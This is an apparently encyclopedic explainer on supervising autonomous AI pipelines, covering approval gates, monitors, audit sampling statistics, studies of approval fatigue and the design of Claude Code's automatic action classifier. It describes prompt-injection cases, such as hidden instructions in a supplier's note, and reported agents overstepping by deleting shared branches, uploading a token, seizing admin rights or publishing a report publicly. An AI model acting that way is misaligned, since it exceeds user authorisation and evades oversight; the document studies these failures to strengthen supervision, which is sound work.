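# Human supervision of autonomous AI task pipelines: monitoring, auditing and intervention

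## What it means to supervise AI work without approving each step

Human supervision of an AI pipeline means watching, checking and correcting an AI system that runs without approval at every step. A pipeline is a sequence of tasks that the system carries out on many items, such as reading documents, sorting cases, writing code or sending instructions to other software. For example, an insurer's system might read 100,000 letters a day and file each one under a type of claim. Checking every letter for 30 seconds, which is barely enough time to compare it with its label, would take about 833 hours a day. The insurer would need about 104 clerks, each working eight hours without a break.

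Approving each step takes even longer when the work is done by an agent, an AI system that plans and takes a series of actions with software tools. One letter may lead to a database search, a payment and a reply. With 20 such steps per letter, spending half a minute on each step would take almost 17,000 hours a day. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) accepts that people cannot approve every action in such long chains. It instead recommends human decisions at defined points, which developers and deployers should match to the risk, reversibility and sensitivity of the action. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, describes oversight as shifting from giving commands to allocating attention. If the insurer can pay four clerks rather than 104, someone has to decide what those four will review.

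### In, on and out of the loop

The usual names for these arrangements come largely from the debate about weapons. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), which argued for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, classified robotic weapons by the person's role. A weapon with a human in the loop selects a target and fires only on a human command. With a human on the loop, it can do both by itself while an operator watches and can override it. With a human out of the loop, it acts without any human input. At the insurer, a clerk is in the loop if no letter reaches its file until the clerk has confirmed the label, and on the loop if the system files letters by itself but the clerk can stop or correct it. The Spanish government's data portal, datos.gob.es (2026), gives an everyday example of a system with a human out of the loop, a climate control system that adjusts a building's temperature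 from sensor readings.

The term "human in the loop" comes from several fields, which helps to explain why people use it so loosely. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, 2026) trace it to aviation, where the person prevents unintended harm; to autonomous weapons, where the person authorises consequential actions; and to machine learning, where people's responses help to train the model.

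*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) distinguishes a person in the loop from a person on the loop by their causal role in decisions. A person in the loop is a gate, because the process produces no decision without their contribution. A person on the loop is a switch, because the process produces decisions by default but the person can prevent or change them. Baum and Laux illustrate the difference with the automation scale of Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000). At level 5, the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves. At level 6, it gives the human a limited time to veto and then goes ahead. If the human doesn't respond, the level 5 system does nothing and the level 6 system acts. An approval prompt is a gate because the system can't take the specific action it describes until a person allows it.

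In practice the categories overlap, often because the human has too little time to intervene. Human Rights Watch discussed the C-RAM, an American gun system that shoots down incoming rockets and mortar shells. The robotics writer Peter W. Singer reported that its operator has half a second to override a decision and that few operators are willing to challenge the machine. For such reasons, Human Rights Watch counted a weapon as fully autonomous if supervision was so limited that the human on the loop was effectively out of the loop.

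An approval gate can fail in the same way. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), describes a risk tool that police in Durham, England, deployed in 2017. Officers kept the final decision on custody or rehabilitation but frequently followed the tool's recommendation. The EDPS borrows the term "quasi-automation" for such arrangements, in which a human signs off on a decision that the software has, for most purposes, already made.

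The label also depends on which process is being supervised. Baum and Laux imagine a self-driving car that asks for confirmation before it changes lanes, chooses its own route unless the driver objects, and brakes in an emergency too fast for anyone to step in. The driver is in the loop for lanes and on the loop for routes. The driver may still be able to set the brakes' sensitivity beforehand, which Baum and Laux call anticipatory supervision. They distinguish it from synchronous supervision, where a person watches live and can act at once, and from asynchronous supervision, where a person reads the logs daily or weekly and can change only what the system does later. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), a three-month study, classes its own setting as asynchronous because people reviewed the system periodically. If the insurer holds back a whole day's letters until a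 clerk has reviewed the batch, however, Baum and Laux class that review as synchronous with a delay, because the correction can still arrive before any letter takes effect.

Baum and Laux also hold that only people on the loop provide oversight proper, and they read the EU AI Act's demand for effective oversight this way. On their view, someone whose approval the process needs is part of the process. This is partly a dispute about words, because a clerk who refuses a bad payment at an approval step prevents the loss just as surely as one who cancels it from outside. But a clerk who must both keep the work moving and judge the system has two conflicting jobs. Where one person must do both, Baum and Laux suggest that someone independent should review the overall pattern of decisions.

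### Four tools of supervision

Supervisors who cannot approve each step have alerts, audit samples, escalation and intervention to work with.

A monitor is an automated system, often itself an AI model, that reads another system's work and sends an alert when one item or action may need attention. It can read all 100,000 letters and pick out a single bad one, but it will tend to miss kinds of error that neither its rules nor its training covers. If the insurer's pipeline holds a flagged letter until a clerk clears it, the alert comes before the harm. If the monitor instead works overnight through traces, the records of what an agent read, which tools it called and what it wrote, the payment may have gone out hours before the alert.

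An audit sample is a set of items, drawn at random unless stated otherwise, that people check to estimate the quality of the rest. The checkers can notice errors that nobody thought to write a rule for, and their count gives an estimated error rate for the whole pipeline. A sample is unlikely to include any particular bad item. If people check 300 letters out of 100,000, each letter has a 0.3% chance of inspection. The check usually happens after any harm is done, unless the organisation releases nothing until the sample has passed. Some public bodies accept sampling in place of full checking. The State of Oregon's *Human in the loop documentation* (2026) says sampling may be sufficient human review for repetitive processes such as turning scanned pages into text with AI.

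How much a sample reveals depends on the people who check it. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that reviewers record their own judgment before seeing the AI's answer (a blind review), because people tend to agree with an answer they have already seen. They also propose planting known errors among the items. If a clerk finds 40 of 50 planted errors, the insurer can estimate how often the clerk misses errors as well as how often the system makes them.

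Escalation passes a case from the automated process to a person under a stated rule. The insurer might send a clerk every claim above £10,000, or every letter on which the system reports low confidence. This brings in a person before harm occurs, but only for cases the rule describes, so a letter that the system misreads with high confidence goes through without review. The EDPS lists as a flawed assumption the belief that automated systems will hand over unusual cases of their own accord. A system may detect high uncertainty and carry on if nobody has built a mechanism for handing over. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that an agent that keeps acting while a question is pending may have produced further effects by the time a person refuses. It also warns against naming a responsible person who lacks the power to act, since that "assigns accountability without control".

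Intervention is a person's act that changes, pauses, stops or reverses what the system is doing. It depends on the other tools to find faults. At 100,000 letters a day the system files about 69 a minute, so a fault that a clerk notices after an hour has already affected more than 4,000 letters. Stopping the system protects the letters still to come, but the earlier ones need reversal, which may not be possible. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) doubts that emergency kill switches and rollbacks will always be effective against AI agents, particularly where their actions are irreversible. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) adds that when an agent asks a question after an irreversible act, it only notifies the person, who can no longer control what happened. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* therefore advises putting human checkpoints where the evidence shows that a person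 can still change the outcome.

### Counting a monitor's mistakes

Suppose the insurer's system misfiles 1,000 of its 100,000 letters in a day, and a monitor reads every letter. The counts below are invented.

| | Monitor flags | Monitor lets through | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Misfiled letters | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Correctly filed letters | 1,980 | 97,020 | 99,000 |
| Total | 2,880 | 97,120 | 100,000 |

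The false-positive rate is the share of harmless or correct items that the monitor wrongly flags, here 1,980 out of 99,000, or 2%. The false-negative rate is the share of harmful or wrong items that it lets through, here 100 out of 1,000, or 10%. Precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful or wrong, here 900 out of 2,880, or about 31%. More than two in three alerts are false despite the 2% false-positive rate, because that rate applies to 99,000 correct letters. At 30 seconds each, checking the flagged letters takes 24 hours of clerks' time a day, compared with 833 hours for checking every letter.

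Precision can also change while the monitor stays the same. If the filing system improves and misfiles only 100 letters a day, the same monitor catches 90 of them and raises 1,998 false alerts, so precision drops to about 4%. The clerks then open about 23 alerts for each real error they find. The insurer can reduce false alerts by making the monitor less sensitive, but the monitor will then miss more errors.

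Misses are harder to count than false positives. A clerk can identify a false positive by checking the alert, but the 100 missed letters are among 97,120 that nobody opens. To estimate the false-negative rate, the clerks have to read a random sample of the letters that the monitor let through.

### How much a clean sample can show

Clerks who draw *n* items at random and find no error have not shown that the error rate is zero. Call the true rate *p*. Each item is then correct with probability 1 − *p*, and all *n* are correct with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The higher the rate, the less likely a clean sample becomes. For an upper 95% bound, one looks for the rate at which a clean sample would turn up only 5% of the time:

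(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is about −*p*, so the bound is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, explained the rule to surgeons and credited it to a 1983 paper by the statistician James Hanley. They recommended it for samples above 30, though even at *n* = 20 it gives 15%, close to the exact figure of 14%. They applied it to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had lost a limb or died from a major vascular injury. The upper bound on the risk ranged from 0.4% to 12%, depending on the series.

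For *n* = 300 the rule gives 3/300, or 1%; the exact value is 0.99%. A clean sample of 300 letters takes the insurer two and a half hours to check, and that day's 100,000 letters could still include up to 1,000 misfiled ones. The bound barely depends on the total number of letters, so 300 clean letters out of 10 million would give the same 1%. Lowering it to 0.1% takes 3,000 clean letters and 25 hours, and lowering it to 0.01% takes 30,000 letters and 250 hours. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* would let developers relax approval requirements as agents demonstrate reliability. Where one error in 10,000 is too many, demonstrating reliability takes about 30,000 checked actions with no errors.

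A small sample may reveal little about how well a monitor works. About 0.1% of the letters that the monitor in the table let through are wrong, so a random sample of 300 of them will contain no error roughly 73% of the time. A clean result would be consistent with as many as 971 misses, so the clerks could not tell this monitor, which catches 90% of errors, from one that catches fewer than half.

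The rule holds only if the sample is random, errors occur independently of one another and the checkers recognise every error. A clerk who finds 40 of 50 planted errors catches about 80% of errors, which raises the bound for 300 letters from 1% to 1.25%. The rule no longer applies once the sample contains an error; with one error, the same reasoning gives a bound of about 4.7/*n*, or 1.6% for 300 letters. The bound is also not a best guess. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2002) warns that using upper bounds to be conservative may backfire in later calculations. An insurer that budgeted for 1,000 misfiled letters after every clean sample might be paying to correct errors that do not exist.

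### Where the problem comes from

Engineers faced this problem long before language models existed. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people could direct partly automatic undersea vehicles and manipulators. This is called supervisory control, and Sheridan and Hennessy (1984), in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, compared it to running an office. A supervisor gives general directions, and the staff turn them into detailed actions and report back in summary. A computer can take the place of the staff. The human plans, instructs the computer, monitors it, intervenes when necessary, and learns from the result to plan better when the cycle repeats. Sheridan and Hennessy assumed that the supervisor cannot be aware of everything that happens in the system. They paid particular attention to trust, because operators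 act on how trustworthy a system seems to them, regardless of how reliable it is. Operators who trust a system too little spend their time checking low-level functions. Operators can also trust a system too much, and Sheridan and Hennessy cite work in which fairly inexperienced operators handed a task to a computer even though the available evidence showed that they did it better and faster themselves.

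*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explained why the job left to the supervisor is hard. Designers automate what they know how to automate and leave the operator the rest, which is mostly to watch the machinery and take over when it fails. But skill fades without use, so an expert who has spent months watching may be a novice again by the time something unusual goes wrong. Drawing on laboratory studies of vigilance, Bainbridge also noted that people can keep effective visual attention on a display where very little happens for only about half an hour. An automatic alarm must therefore do the watching, and then somebody has to notice when the alarm breaks. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. And if the computer is there because it decides faster and better than a person, the person cannot check its decisions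 as it makes them and can only judge broadly whether they look acceptable, which Bainbridge called "an impossible task". The suggested remedies included a period of manual control in each shift, practice on simulators, and automatic systems that fail obviously rather than gradually. The most successful systems, which seldom need anyone to step in, may need the greatest investment in training.

Mitchell and colleagues extend the argument to AI agents, whose users may answer so many approval prompts that they stop paying close attention to what they approve, a problem known as approval fatigue. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* is more cautious and treats the comparison between process plants and software agents as an analogy not backed by measurements. That caution seems right on at least one point, since Bainbridge's half-hour limit concerned displays on which almost nothing happens, whereas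 a person supervising agents may face a steady stream of text and requests.

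## How well people catch dangerous actions when asked to approve each one

Anthropic, an AI company, has measured how well people judge approval prompts from Claude Code, its coding agent, which writes and runs software on a user's computer. In manual mode, the agent asks for permission before it runs a command or changes a file. For the experiment, reported in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers and gave them coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded the tester's answer. Approving it did no damage, because only the text on the screen had changed.

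Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate fell from about 17% for dangerous commands that came early in a session to about 5% for those that came after 50 or more earlier prompts. This decline is consistent with approval fatigue, but fatigue accounts for only a small part of the low refusal rate. If testers had refused at the early rate throughout, about 179 would have refused and 874 would still have approved. The decline may also partly reflect which testers reached 50 prompts, since people who approve without reading get there sooner.

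The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have taken less care than a developer whose files are at stake, though knowing they were being assessed may have made them more careful. The article does not report how often they refused harmless commands, so the 143 may have recognised the danger or may simply have refused a lot. Anthropic was also testing its own product, and it reported the results in an announcement that made an automated check the default for individual and team subscribers. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, agreed that asking people to click "OK" every few steps does not make them safe, but wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate claims about how well the check resists malicious instructions hidden in what an agent reads.

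### What a person adds to the automated check

The automated check is an AI classifier that decides whether each action may go ahead. It blocked 937 (89.0%) of the same 1,053 dangerous commands. Anthropic reports that the check blocked 800 commands that the tester approved, and that testers refused 6 that the check allowed. Since testers refused 143 commands in total, both the testers and the check stopped 137 (143 − 6), and neither stopped the remaining 110 (1,053 − 137 − 800 − 6).

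| | Check blocked | Check allowed | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring commands to pass both the check and the human tester would have blocked 943 of 1,053 (89.6%), compared with 89.0% for the check alone.

The testers refused 6 of the 116 commands that the check allowed, or about 5%, compared with nearly 15% of the commands that it blocked. If their errors had been unrelated to the check's errors, they would have refused about 16 of the 116, matching their overall refusal rate of 13.6%. A chi-squared test puts the probability of so large a gap arising by chance at about 0.5%, if each session counts as an independent trial. The gap is probably because some commands look harmless to both software and people. If so, multiplying the two layers' miss rates overestimates their combined safety.

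The calculation assumes that people would behave the same way if the check screened prompts first, which the experiment did not test. They might read more carefully because only a few prompts reached them, or less carefully because they believed the check had already dealt with the danger.

### Why other experiments found higher catch rates

In three other experiments from 2026, people who were shown approval prompts caught far more of the dangerous actions. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) asked 80 volunteers to each judge 12 requests from a simulated agent, half of them unsafe. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an assistant through a scripted day of 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond the assigned task,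 for example by reading the user's private messages. *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* (Wauters, 2026) analysed 409,000 decisions from a browser game in which players approve or deny an agent's commands under time pressure.

| Experiment | Who judged | Unsafe share of requests | Unsafe requests refused |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Anthropic | 1,053 paid testers | one per session | 13.6% |
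| Hossain and colleagues, plain prompt | 20 volunteers | 50% | 45.0% |
| Hossain and colleagues, most helpful prompt | 20 volunteers | 50% | 75.8% |
| Yan, approval of every action | 34 non-developers | 39% | 59.6% |
| Wauters | players of a public game | about 34% | about 66% |

The studies differ in too many ways to attribute the gap to one cause. Anthropic's study defined "unsafe" as a clearly dangerous command, while Yan's sometimes included favours the user simply hadn't requested. In Yan's study, 30 of the 34 people asked to approve each action let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight. But whether people expect a threat probably matters most. Wauters's players knew they were looking for threats, and about a third of what they saw was a threat. Anthropic's testers were busy coding and saw one dangerous prompt in a whole session. Daily work is closer to the second case,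 as Wauters acknowledges, so the higher figures are a poor guide to how well people catch dangerous actions in practice.

Whether people catch a dangerous action also depends on what the approval prompt shows. Hossain and colleagues describe a user who asks an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file and then ask for approval to send it to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so nothing in the request shows that the file contains raw invoice rows.

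The study compared four prompts with increasing amounts of help. With a short description of the action, volunteers approved 55.0% of unsafe requests. Showing the exact details of the action cut this to 43.3%, and adding the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps cut it to 32.5%. The fourth prompt gave the same facts as the third but also stated their combined consequence, for example that the attachment came from raw invoice rows. Approvals of unsafe requests fell to 24.2%, although with 20 people per group this last drop could be due to chance. The median decision time rose from 16 seconds with the plainest prompt to 33 seconds with the fullest, and people approved slightly fewer of the harmless requests.

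People may not read the information on screen before they approve an action. Players of Wauters's game missed only 11.7% of obviously destructive commands, such as one that deletes everything on the disk. But they approved 64.7% of requests to run a script with the harmless-sounding name "analyze", even though the log just above the prompt showed that the script sent data to an outside server.

### Approval in daily use

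Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) had put the figure at 93% in March. A high approval rate alone is weak evidence that people miss dangerous actions, because if one prompt in a thousand is dangerous, a perfect reviewer will approve 99.9% of prompts. The experiment does show that people approve things they should not, because the right answer there was always to refuse.

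Many users turn off some or all approval prompts. According to Anthropic, 25% of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks. As of June 2026, about half of active command-line users of Claude Code had written rules that let certain commands run without asking, and most of those rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined 290 reports about agents and files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt did not give enough information for a meaningful decision.

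Developers who say they review an agent's code carefully still often approve its actions without close review. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% also said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure for the other developers was 67%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Developers who knew of security or privacy problems with agents were more likely to approve without close review than those who did not (70% against 43%). Heavier use of agents might explain this gap, although it remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used them. The results are self-reported, and the sample does not represent developers in general.

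The same users who approve nearly every action reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code shows them, according to Anthropic. A plan describes what the agent intends to do before it starts, in terms the user can compare with what they asked for.

Experienced users seem to move away from approving single actions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) found that people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% among people with around 10 sessions. (A turn is the stretch of work between the agent starting and stopping.) Anthropic interprets this as people changing their method to let the agent run and step in when something needs correcting. In the terms used earlier, they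 move from in the loop to on the loop.

Experienced users may interrupt more often for reasons other than better supervision. Anthropic notes that they may take on harder tasks, which need more human input, and that the default settings push new users towards approving each action. Someone who approves each action can also say no at the prompt, and so has less need to interrupt. The averages also don't show that the people who approve automatically are the ones who interrupt. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* plays down the result, saying that experienced users "don't intervene much more often".

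Most interruptions have little to do with danger. In Anthropic's data, people most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), and next most often because the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Similarly, 65% of the developers whom Wu and colleagues surveyed had stepped in because the agent misunderstood the task, and 34% because it was about to run a risky or destructive command. A rising interruption rate is evidence that people are paying attention, but the autonomy study did not test whether they would notice one harmful command among hundreds of harmless ones.

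### Four ways that supervision can fail

Psychologists have documented several mechanisms that could make a supervisor miss a dangerous action, and they work over very different lengths of time.

Vigilance declines over minutes or hours. Mackworth (1948), in *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search*, asked people to watch a pointer move round a blank dial in regular steps and report the occasional double step. They missed markedly more double steps after the first half hour of a two-hour watch. Answering approval prompts is less passive, but it can become a habit. Wauters found a similar decline on a smaller scale. Players improved over the first few commands and then missed more threats towards the end, though the approaching deadline may have made them hurry.

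Automation bias is the tendency to go along with an automated system even when other evidence contradicts it. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave some participants in a simulated flight task a computer aid that was very reliable but not perfect. These participants missed events that the aid did not flag, and followed its wrong advice even when reliable instruments contradicted it. Participants without the aid did better at monitoring. Similarly, a developer who has watched an agent issue 50 sensible commands has some reason to trust the next one, and may then approve a bad one.

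Anchoring is the tendency for people's judgments to shift toward an answer they have already seen, and blind review is meant to prevent it. In *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune, then asked participants what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. The median guess was 25 when the wheel stopped at 10, and 45 when it stopped at 65. An approval prompt likewise shows the agent's choice before the person has thought about what the right action would be. The finding applies less directly here, since the person is judging an action rather than estimating a number.

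Loss of skill takes months, so it cannot explain why refusals fell within a single session of Anthropic's experiment, but it could lower the level at which a supervisor starts. In *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths in the bowel. In examinations performed without the AI, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, 28.4% of the time before the AI was introduced and 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so other changes at the centres could have contributed.

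### Does oversight wear down the overseer?

Mitchell and colleagues combine these mechanisms to argue that long use of automation weakens what people need to supervise an agent, including attention, critical judgment, awareness of what the system is doing and skill in the task itself. The user is trying to get their own work done while also judging the agent's steps and, like Bainbridge's operators, gets less practice at stepping in as the system improves.

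A position paper describes a possible feedback loop but does not measure it. Developers train and evaluate models partly on how users respond. If tired users approve quickly and developers count approval as success, training may favour confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to approve, which would weaken scrutiny further.

Mitchell and colleagues answer the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines, by arguing that a search engine returns documents for the user to assess, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise while the work is under way. They concede that better tools are part of the answer but argue that explanations can mislead and that no interface cures the tiredness of a long session. The results from Hossain and colleagues give some support to both halves of that reply, because the best prompt more than halved unsafe approvals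 but still let through almost a quarter.

Claude Code's users reject 39% of plans, which suggests that supervising agents doesn't wear down people's judgment in general. Apparently they can still disagree with the agent when it gives them something they can judge. Other results also suggest that fatigue is only part of the problem. Anthropic's testers approved about 83% of dangerous commands early in their sessions, before much fatigue could set in. In Yan's experiment, one group received 10 prompts instead of 18 because a model had screened out some harmless actions. This group blocked 53.9% of the actions that went too far, no better than the 59.6% among people who judged every action. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people overseeing an agent ran tests and inspected its output but never produced the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. They were as confident on tasks where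 they missed defects as on tasks where they found them.

Still, people may reject a plan because they prefer another approach or have changed their minds, so the rejection rate doesn't measure how often they catch dangerous plans. Nobody has counted the bad plans among the 61% that they accept. Plans also come up less often than permission prompts, so users may be less tired when they read one. The rejection rate doesn't show whether supervisors gradually lose skill, which researchers could test only by following the same supervisors for months and occasionally having them work without the agent.

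The finding fits the paper's recommendations better than its slogan. Mitchell and colleagues recommend treating expert attention as scarce, and having the agent finish a logical unit of work before presenting it for review as a whole. Reviewing a plan similarly lets the user make one considered judgment instead of many small ones. But they warn that developers tend to treat a plan as a faithful guide to what the agent will do. In the invoice example, the user could have read and approved a good plan to send the auditor summary totals, and the agent would still have met the hidden instructions afterwards.

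## Claude Code's automatic check on agent actions

An agent's actions still need to be checked after the user approves its plan. In Claude Code's auto mode, the classifier from Anthropic's experiment with paid testers checks them in the user's place. In Baum and Laux's terms, the classifier is a gate, and a person takes over from it only after it has repeatedly blocked actions.

Anthropic built auto mode mainly for people who had switched off approval prompts. The company keeps a log of incidents involving its own agents. In one, an agent misread an instruction and deleted branches (parallel versions of a project's code) from a shared server. In another, an agent uploaded an engineer's access token to a computing cluster. Anthropic calls such behaviour overeager, meaning that the agent is trying to help but goes further than the user would approve. An agent may also make an honest mistake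 about what an action affects, follow hostile instructions hidden in something it reads (prompt injection), or pursue a goal of its own. The classifier should block a dangerous action whatever the cause, but Anthropic tuned it to overeager behaviour and honest mistakes because the company had real examples of those.

### Which actions the classifier checks

Many actions never reach the classifier. Claude Code first applies any rules that the user or their organisation has written to allow, forbid or require approval for particular actions. If no rule applies, it allows edits to files inside the project folder and actions that only read information, such as searching files. The classifier checks most other actions, including operating system commands, web requests, calls to outside services and changes to files elsewhere on the computer.

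Edits inside the project folder skip the check because they are frequent and each check takes time. Developers can usually inspect and undo them later through version control, which records changes to the project. Later review is not enough if a file in the folder controls a running system, because an edit may take effect before anyone reviews it.

Auto mode also suspends the broad permissions that many users have given the agent, such as a rule that lets it run any Python program, but it keeps narrow rules in force. Anthropic warns in its configuration guide that a narrow rule can still let a destructive command through if the rule covers the start of the command but its writer did not foresee the rest. Users can instead send every shell command to the classifier, though this means more waiting.

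When the agent delegates part of its work to another agent, the classifier reviews the assignment before the second agent starts. Without this step, the second agent's work would look authorised, because the first agent's instruction takes the place of the user's message. The classifier then checks the second agent's actions as they happen and reviews its work at the end. If the final review finds a problem, the first agent still receives the second agent's report, but with a warning attached.

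### Why the classifier doesn't read the agent's explanations

The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, which are the exact commands and requests the agent has proposed. Anthropic removes the agent's messages so that they can't lead the classifier to a bad decision. For example, an agent about to delete a branch might write that the user had implicitly approved this earlier. Because the classifier doesn't see that claim, it has to compare the deletion with what the user actually wrote.

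The classifier doesn't receive tool results either, because hostile instructions usually arrive in them. Suppose a web page contains an instruction to send a file of passwords to an outside address. Even without the page, the classifier can detect that the agent is about to send passwords somewhere the user never mentioned. A separate program scans the tool results and warns the agent about content that looks like an attempt to redirect it.

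Anthropic tried other combinations of inputs for the classifier. When the classifier also read the agent's messages and the tool results, it did worse on overeager actions. When it read only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

Hiding tool results from the classifier can lead it to approve actions it should block. If a user asks the agent to cancel "my job", the agent may look up a list of jobs and cancel one by its number. The classifier receives the number but not the list that shows whose job it is. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested nine AI models as checkers, giving them explicit rules about which jobs the agent could cancel. The models approved 60% of forbidden cancellations without the tool results and 4% with them.

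Yang and colleagues used a checking procedure modelled on a rival product, Qwen Code, and did not plant hostile text in what the checkers read. Showing tool results to Claude Code's classifier might therefore fix these misses but also expose it to prompt injection. Anthropic has since chosen a compromise in which Claude Code gathers a few specific facts for the classifier. For example, before a command that could discard unsaved work, Claude Code checks whether there is any.

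### Reversibility and permission

The classifier judges an action by how much damage it could do and whether the user authorised it. Many of the default rules block actions that are hard to undo, such as mass deletion in cloud storage or a force push, which overwrites a project's shared history. Others block actions that reach outside the user's own environment. By default, the classifier trusts only the project folder and the online copies of the project the user had already connected, so an organisation has to list any other servers it trusts.

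Most of these blocks are soft, meaning the user can lift them with a specific request. Asking the agent to force-push a particular branch authorises the push, but asking it to "clean up the repo" (the project's files and history) does not. According to Anthropic's guide to permission modes, general permission to force-push is not enough either, because the user must name the branch. An approval normally covers one action, not later ones like it.

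Users can also forbid things that the rules would allow, for example by writing "don't push". The classifier looks for such limits in the conversation each time it checks an action. If Claude Code shortens a long conversation and drops the message, the limit is lost, so a rule that denies the action is safer.

A few blocks are hard, meaning that no request to the agent can lift them. The built-in hard rule covers data exfiltration, which means sending code or secrets to an outside party. A user who wants to do this has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. Organisations can add their own hard rules. Separately, a user's allow rules cannot approve a command that deletes a critical location, such as the user's entire home folder.

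In one case Anthropic describes, one of its employees asked for read-only access to billing data, and Claude tried to assign a role with full administrative control. In another, a report failed to upload to an internal drive, and Claude tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. The classifier stopped both actions.

Anthropic has also loosened some rules. In March, the classifier blocked pushes straight to a project's main branch, the version that everyone shares. By November it allowed them, unless the content of the push broke another rule. A team that wants a person to approve each push can add a rule that forces an approval prompt. That rule matches commands by their wording, so it may miss a push that the agent writes differently.

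### Two stages and their error rates

The classifier works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no without reasoning, under instructions to block when in doubt. If it lets an action pass, the action runs. If it flags the action, the second stage rereads the same material and reasons step by step before deciding. Anthropic limits reasoning to flagged actions because it takes time and computing power.

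In March 2026, Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 tool calls from its employees' work, 52 real overeager actions, and 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data.

| | False-positive rate, real work | False-negative rate, overeager actions | False-negative rate, artificial leaks |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage can only release actions that the first stage flagged, so it can reduce false blocks but can't catch anything the first stage missed. On these figures, it releases about 95% of the harmless actions that the first stage stopped, along with about 11% of the overeager ones.

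In a session with 500 harmless actions that need checking, the full two-stage system would wrongly block about two (500 × 0.4%), while the first stage alone would block more than 40. Most blocks may still be false, because dangerous actions are rare. If one in 1,000 checked actions were dangerous, then out of 100,000 actions the full system would block 83 of the 100 dangerous ones and about 400 harmless ones, so only 17% of its blocks would be correct (its precision). The first stage alone would block 93 dangerous actions and nearly 8,500 harmless ones, a precision of about 1%.

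The 17% miss rate is uncertain because it rests on only 52 actions, of which the classifier allowed about nine, giving a 95% interval of roughly 9% to 30%. Anthropic collected actions that an employee refused or someone flagged afterwards, so the set leaves out anything that nobody noticed. Anthropic also used this set to tune the first stage, so that stage's 6.6% may be better than it would be on new cases.

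In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly judged that the user had permitted the action. It might treat "clean up the PR" (pull request, a proposed set of changes) as consent to a force push, or treat approval of one action as covering a similar one. Anthropic tried rewriting the classifier's instructions but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

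Auto mode is a large improvement for someone who has turned off all prompts, but Anthropic concedes that it is arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully. The later experiment with paid testers suggests that few people do.

### What happens after a block

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way without trying to get around the block, then continues working. If every block halted the session, false positives would make long tasks impractical. At a false-positive rate of 0.4%, and assuming independent errors, a session of 500 harmless checked actions has only about a 13% chance of finishing without a false block. An agent working overnight would probably stop at a false block and wait until morning. When the agent can continue, a false block usually requires only one retry.

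An agent that keeps working after a block can keep attempting actions that get blocked, so auto mode pauses after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. Claude Code then goes back to asking the user to approve actions. If the user approves the action it asks about, auto mode resumes.

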